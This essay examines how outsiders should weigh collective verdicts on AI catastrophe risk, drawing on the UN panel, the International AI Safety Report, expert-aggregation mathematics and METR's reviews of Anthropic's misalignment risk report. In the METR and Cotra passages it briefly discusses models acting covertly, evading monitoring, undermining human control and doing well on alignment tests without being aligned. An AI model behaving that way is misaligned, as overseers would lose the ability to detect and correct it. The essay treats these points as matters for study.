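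Tucker and colleagues also point out that the panel does not state how it decides what to include when its members disagree, or what counts as a consensus. I don't think this objection can be answered from the report, where the panel says only that it exercised full discretion.

Tucker and colleagues raise two concerns about influence. The first is that governments might filter the panel's findings, though the UN's *FAQ* had already stated that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The second is about money and private interests. The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. According to the *FAQ*, members have to disclose any interests that could create a conflict, but the report does not publish these disclosures. Tucker and colleagues mention that the European Medicines Agency puts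 its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps its experts' declarations confidential and has a committee review them. They stress that they have no evidence of improper influence.

Another objection is that the panel relies on results from AI companies and groups close to them, even though it warns that these companies largely design the safety tests of their own systems. Excluding such evidence would be a mistake, because companies often know things about their systems that nobody else does. But the panel could label it, as Bengio and colleagues do by putting an asterisk beside references such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their own models. This at least lets readers see how much of a finding depends on such sources.

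Finally, Tucker and colleagues ask why the panel gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk so much prominence, and suspect that this reflects the interests of its best-known members. The report's contents only partly support this. It has long passages on languages, children's rights, schools, farming and inequality between countries, and rather little on how a catastrophe would happen. But Tucker and colleagues are right that a panel should explain how it chose its priorities, because the report also gives no explanation to readers who think catastrophe deserves more space.

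### How forty people could decide

Tucker and colleagues propose that the panel publish its method, including its threshold for a consensus and how it treats minority views. They don't say what that threshold should be. They also want the panel to publish summaries of its meetings and its responses to outside experts, and to set out competing positions using a consistent scale of confidence.

A two-thirds vote is an obvious candidate, but it can produce a contradictory report. Suppose the 40 members vote on whether each of the three conditions for loss of control will be met by 2050, and then on whether all three will be:

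| Members | Capabilities | Propensity | Opportunity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 13 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 13 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total voting yes | 27 | 27 | 27 | 1 |

Twenty-seven is just over two-thirds of 40. The panel would therefore declare that each condition will be met and, by 39 votes to 1, that they will not all be met. Requiring more than three-quarters of the votes (at least 31) would prevent this particular contradiction. But few interesting statements about catastrophe are likely to win 31 votes, so the panel would either say nothing on the subject or go back to saying what "may" happen.

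Recorded dissents avoid this difficulty because they do not require the panel to agree. Judges often publish them, and the climate panel's rules already provide for something similar. Publishing the number of members behind each position would address the usual worry that one stubborn member gets as much attention as the other 39. Some members might hesitate to contradict their employer or government in public, so the panel could follow the Delphi study and publish the reasons without the names.

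Voting is probably the wrong method for assessing catastrophe. Publishing all 40 members' probabilities for one stated threshold would show whether "broad consensus" on this point means that nearly everyone says about 5 percent or that half say 0.1 percent and half say 30 percent. It would not make the answers accurate, since many members would be guessing about fields they do not know.

### Who can correct them

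The two bodies differ most in who comments on the text before it appears:

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | A team of just over 30 | The 40 members, with drafting help from UN staff |
| Who decides | The writers jointly, with the chair ultimately responsible | The members, by a "broad consensus" with no stated threshold |
| Who comments first | Outside specialists, national nominees, companies and civil society groups | Mainly the members themselves, with wider consultation to follow |
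| How it shows dissent on catastrophe | "Some experts" and "others", with reasons but no numbers | Hardly at all |
| Next chance to correct it | A later edition | Thematic briefs and the 2027 report |

On this comparison, the International AI Safety Report has the better procedure for catching mistakes, because many people outside the writing team read it before publication. The UN panel has a stronger claim to represent the world's governments, which supports its legitimacy but does not make its findings more likely to be true. The panel also had only three months, which left little time for outside review, though the 2027 report could include it.

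Events can also correct a report if it contains statements that could turn out to be wrong. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported an expert forecast that AI had an even chance of solving 75 percent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2030. In July, the UN panel put the best score on FrontierMath at 88 percent. Readers can now see that those experts expected much slower progress, and can adjust for this when reading their other forecasts. They won't be able to test the panel's sentence on catastrophe this way, because "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" will be as defensible in 2050 as it is today, even if no catastrophe has happened.

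## How much weight a collective verdict deserves

Few readers of an international AI report can check its claims about biology, computer security and machine learning for themselves. They have to judge the group that wrote it by signs that an outsider can see. Goldman discussed this problem for individual experts in the same 2001 paper that defined expertise. He imagined a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other, and he listed five kinds of evidence that could help the layperson choose:

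1. the quality of each expert's arguments and replies
2. the number of other experts who agree with each
3. the opinions of people qualified to judge them, including those behind their degrees and other credentials
4. any interests or biases that might explain their views
5. their past records.

Clark, in *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?*, notes problems with several of these signs even for individuals. Judging experts by how well they argue favours smooth talkers over people speaking a second language. Track records can mislead too, because very competent scientists often fail to get the results they hoped for.

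### Outside signs for groups

An outsider can't judge a very large group by vetting every member and trusting the group if most of them pass. A physics collaboration can have nearly 3,000 authors, and author lists are unreliable anyway, since some include famous people who did little and omit others who did a lot. Vetting members individually also ignores how they work together. Someone who is far too cautious and someone who takes too many risks may both be poor judges alone but balance each other in a team.

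Judging a group only by its leader or spokesperson is quicker but not much better. A competent leader can fail to notice a dishonest colleague, and an honest spokesperson can accurately report findings they don't believe. Clark points out that people can sensibly trust a group while distrusting some of its members, if they think its checks would catch bad work. They can also distrust a group even if they trust every member.

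Some of Goldman's signs are hard to apply to a group as a whole, because a group has no PhD and a new panel has no record. Clark therefore adds signs about how a group is organized: whether it discloses conflicts of interest, explains how it reaches decisions, and submits its work to outside review, and whether one powerful member routinely overrides the others. An outsider still has to look at key individuals, because a new director with a financial stake in the results could ruin a group with an excellent record.

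All this takes more time and inside knowledge than most people have. Clark suggests leaving it to professional assessors who would publish their findings, but admits that someone would then have to check the assessors' work.

### How many experts a hundred experts amount to

The number of experts who agree is easy to count, but it is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 voters are each right 60 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time. Suppose instead that half the time they all repeat the same newspaper article, which is also right 60 percent of the time. Their majority is then right only 79 percent of the time, and even a million voters could not get above 80 percent.

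A similar problem affects numerical estimates. Suppose *n* experts make errors of the same typical size, and *r* is the correlation between any two experts' errors. If each estimate has a variance of *v*, their average has a variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. It is therefore only as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.2, 100 experts count as 100/20.8, or about five. The table gives the result for groups of different sizes:

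| Experts | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If experts' errors have an average correlation of *r*, a panel never counts as more than 1/*r* independent experts, however many members it has. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.05 count for more than a thousand with a correlation of 0.2, so a panel usually gains more from adding one person who would make different mistakes than from adding dozens who would make the same ones.

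The formula uses the correlation between experts' errors, not between their opinions, since experts may agree simply because they are all correct. Nobody can measure that correlation for estimates of AI catastrophe, as nobody knows how far off the estimates are. But it is probably well above zero, because both groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated progress in AI.

### Shared people and shared sources

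The bodies that assess AI risk are far from independent of one another. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 tournament, runs the standing panel of experts, and helped the International AI Safety Report with its forecasts of AI capabilities. Both international reports use results from the FrontierMath test. The Safety Report and the standing panel both use METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete.

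Two good panels should both read the best studies, so some overlap is desirable, but it is a mistake to count the same study twice. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI gives novices substantial help in making biological weapons. A careful body would report this 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent if it were false. One such report multiplies the odds by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, raising the probability to 31 percent.

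A second body then reports the same thing. How far the outsider should move depends on where it got its finding:

| What the second body did | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated independently | 4 | 64% |
| Repeated the first body's finding | 1 | 31% |
| One or the other, with equal probability | 1.5 | 40% |

The last row follows because the second body would now agree 90 percent of the time if the claim were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false. An outsider who assumes both bodies investigated independently will therefore be much too confident if one copied the other. Readers can sometimes avoid this mistake by tracing the references to the original experiments and counting those instead of the reports.

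### When agreement is evidence of knowledge

People can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth, such as a common enemy or a shared bias. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge best explains it. *The epistemic significance of consensus* similarly compares shared knowledge with rival explanations of why a particular group agrees.

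Miller gives three conditions under which knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus. The first is social calibration, meaning that the people who agree use their terms the same way and share standards of evidence. The second is an apparent consilience of evidence, meaning that different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion. The third is social diversity, which matters because people with different backgrounds and interests are less likely to share a bias.

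Agreement about AI catastrophe does badly on the first condition. The forecasting tournament defined a catastrophe as the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity, while in the Delphi study a loss of $100 billion could count as one. Even if both groups had given a probability of 10 percent, they would not have agreed, because they were judging different events. The second condition is hard to check when several reports draw on the same few sources. The UN panel, whose members come from many countries, does better on the third, though people from different countries may still have read the same papers.

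Miller's earlier argument about the 1919 eclipse suggests another test an outsider can apply, which is whether the panel would have reached a different verdict if the evidence had been different. Miller compares unsupported scientific claims to car accidents. Many accidents imply many near misses. Similarly, if scientists often make claims without good evidence, there must also be many cases in which they had good evidence but would have said the same without it. The UN panel's "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" fails this test because it would fit almost any evidence.

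### Should unanimity reassure anyone?

Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that, for a layperson who cannot assess the evidence, agreement among 95 experts out of 100 is often better evidence than agreement among all 100. Scientists sometimes conform to their colleagues' opinions. In the early twentieth century, for example, the eminent physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation that he called N-rays, and several other French physicists then claimed to have seen it too, although it did not exist. One would expect experts who copy each other to be unanimous, so a few dissenters are a sign that the experts have been thinking for themselves.

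In Dellsén's main example, a layperson knows that most of 100 experts accept a theory, and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that nearly all the others followed the majority. Otherwise, each of the others had a 90 percent chance of accepting the theory if it was true and 10 percent if it was false. The theory then gets the most support when 95 experts accept it. If all 100 accept it, it gets only about as much support as if 86 did.

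Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a ten-member panel consists of conformists, who endorse a claim whether it is true or false. Nine times out of ten they endorse it unanimously, and otherwise one member dissents. If the members are not conformists, each independently endorses a true claim 80 percent of the time and a false one 20 percent of the time.

| Members who endorse the claim | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from 50% |
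|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 9 | 52 | 98% |

Ten people judging independently would almost never all endorse a false claim, so if a panel of ten does, its members are almost certainly conformists. Conformists would also have endorsed a true claim, so their unanimity is weak evidence that a claim is true.

The size of the gap depends on treating the members as either complete conformists or completely independent. Real experts are somewhere in between, so nine endorsements would raise the odds much less than this. Dellsén claims only that a few dissenters often strengthen a layperson's evidence. The claim excludes questions on which scientists are very unlikely to be wrong, such as whether the Earth is round, but AI catastrophe is clearly not one of these.

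Dissent can reassure outsiders only if the group lets them see it. A panel that publishes a single agreed text will look unanimous even if a third of its members objected, so readers cannot tell from its apparent unanimity whether members conformed. *Should We Aim for Consensus?* makes the related argument that demanding unanimity harms scientific discussion and makes it less open. It holds that a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the discussion behind it, and that discussion is better when it includes a minority the others cannot simply dismiss.

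### When advisers agree because the question is easy

Agreement can also correlate with accuracy without being a sign of skill. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) tested this on forecasts from iPulse AI, an investment research platform with which Ramdowar is affiliated. Seven AI advisers, all based on Google's Gemini models but told to reason in different ways, predicted how the prices of 232 shares, currencies and other assets would change over about three months. Four rounds of forecasts gave 928 outcomes.

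The advisers' average forecast was much more accurate when they agreed, but so was a rule that always predicted no change:

| Disagreement among the advisers | Average error of the advisers | Average error of predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 points | 9.89 points |
| Second quarter | 13.14 points | 13.09 points |
| Third quarter | 16.10 points | 15.81 points |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 points | 21.15 points |

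The errors are in percentage points of return. Even when the advisers agreed most, they were no better than the simple rule. They mostly agreed about assets with steady prices, which are easy to forecast, so the middle column alone doesn't show that agreement was a sign of good judgement. An asset's past volatility predicted the size of their error better than their disagreement did.

This test is limited because the four rounds overlapped in time, and because the advisers usually predicted small changes, so their errors could not differ much from those of the no-change rule. But human panels need the same comparison with a simple rule, because a panel shows no skill by unanimously and correctly forecasting that no AI catastrophe will happen next month.

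### A review that accepted the conclusion but not the grounds

METR already does for AI companies roughly what Clark hopes professional assessors could do for science. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long assessment of the catastrophic risks from its own systems. The company concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, the tendency of an AI system to pursue goals its developers did not intend.

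Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this conclusion on eight claims, most of which concern three things:

- *Capabilities.* The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- *Alignment.* Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has not noticed, is very unlikely. The expected harm from more limited kinds is low.
- *Safeguards.* Monitoring and other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe in most cases if a model were misaligned.

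In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the alignment training or the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

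A newspaper could accurately report that an outside evaluator had agreed with Anthropic. To see why this would mislead readers, suppose that a catastrophe requires a capable model, misalignment and a failure of the safeguards. The numbers here are invented, and each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

| | Capable | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
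| Company, current model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Reviewer, current model | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Company, next model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| Reviewer, next model | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The company and the reviewer agree exactly on how dangerous the current model is. If the next model is far more capable, the reviewer will think it 25 times as dangerous as the company does, even though neither has changed its mind about alignment or safeguards. Their agreement therefore supports the conclusion only while capabilities stay limited, and it does not support the company's claims about alignment and safeguards.

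An agreement can sometimes be stronger when people reach it for different reasons. If one engineer thinks a bridge is safe because of its steel and another because it has carried heavier loads before, and neither doubts the other's reason, there are two arguments that the bridge is safe. But METR had examined Anthropic's other reasons and found them inadequate, so an outsider should not add them to METR's own.

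In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. It found that the evidence came partly from a small staff survey, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

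METR's own agreement came from a fairly brief review in October that relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it did neither and that they changed none of their conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR much more access for a broader investigation in November but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping its competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take more of METR's reasoning on trust, even though METR has more evidence to base it on.

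Staff at the two organizations also have close personal ties. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too dependent on Anthropic's permission to be a real check on it. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes leaving Anthropic to join METR.

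Such ties probably make METR's errors more correlated with Anthropic's, so METR's agreement is weaker evidence than a stranger's would be. But people who have worked at a company know where to look for problems, and METR's criticisms show that it doesn't simply repeat what Anthropic says. Those criticisms deserve more weight than the agreement, because personal ties tend to make a reviewer too kind.

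Relying on the same methods may be a bigger problem than having friends in common. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of alignment, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. A second group that relied on the same results could be wrong for the same reason, even if its members had never met anyone at those companies.

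### Deferring to a group without a record

One reason to defer to the best available group is that most outsiders know little about the subject. Someone who can't assess the evidence on computer security or government policy is unlikely to do better than people who know at least one of these fields. Medians of many forecasts have also been more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. And people who overrule experts whenever they feel unconvinced will tend to keep the beliefs they already had.

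This argument has a mathematical version. Suppose an outsider's errors are typically *s* times as large as a group's, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. The most accurate weighted average of the two estimates gives the outsider's own estimate a weight of

(1 − *rs*) / (1 + *s*² − 2*rs*)

If an outsider's errors are three times as large as the group's and independent of them, the best weight for the outsider to put on their own estimate is 10 percent. If the correlation between the errors is one third, that weight falls to zero. An outsider who formed an opinion by reading about the same studies as the group could easily have errors this correlated with the group's, and would then do best to adopt the group's estimate.

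But the formula helps only if one knows *s*. When a group has no record on a question, nobody knows whether its errors are a third as large as an outsider's or equally large, in which case the outsider's estimate deserves half the weight. A record on easier questions may not settle this, since accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no relationship to how worried people were about the long run.

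Outsiders also have to decide which group to defer to. Choosing between that tournament's superforecasters (2.1 percent) and its domain experts (12 percent), or deciding how to average them, requires some of the judgement that deferring was supposed to replace. If everyone adopted a panel's number, later surveys would show strong agreement that added nothing to what the panel knew.

A person who rejects every panel for lack of a track record and then relies on a private estimate of 0.01 percent is trusting their own judgement, which has no track record either. The better reason to depart from a group's estimate is specific evidence that the group did not have. For example, METR's results from May 2026 are a good reason to revise the International AI Safety Report's older judgement about AI agents.

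An outsider can also give different weight to different parts of the same verdict. A panel's statements about what current AI systems can do deserve considerable trust if independent testers have confirmed them. Its estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 deserves much less, and is best read alongside the estimates of groups that disagree with it. A government may not need to choose among these estimates. If a precaution is worth taking at a risk of 2 percent, it is also worth taking at 12 percent, provided it works equally well in both cases. The choice matters only for measures worth taking at the higher figure but not at the lower one.
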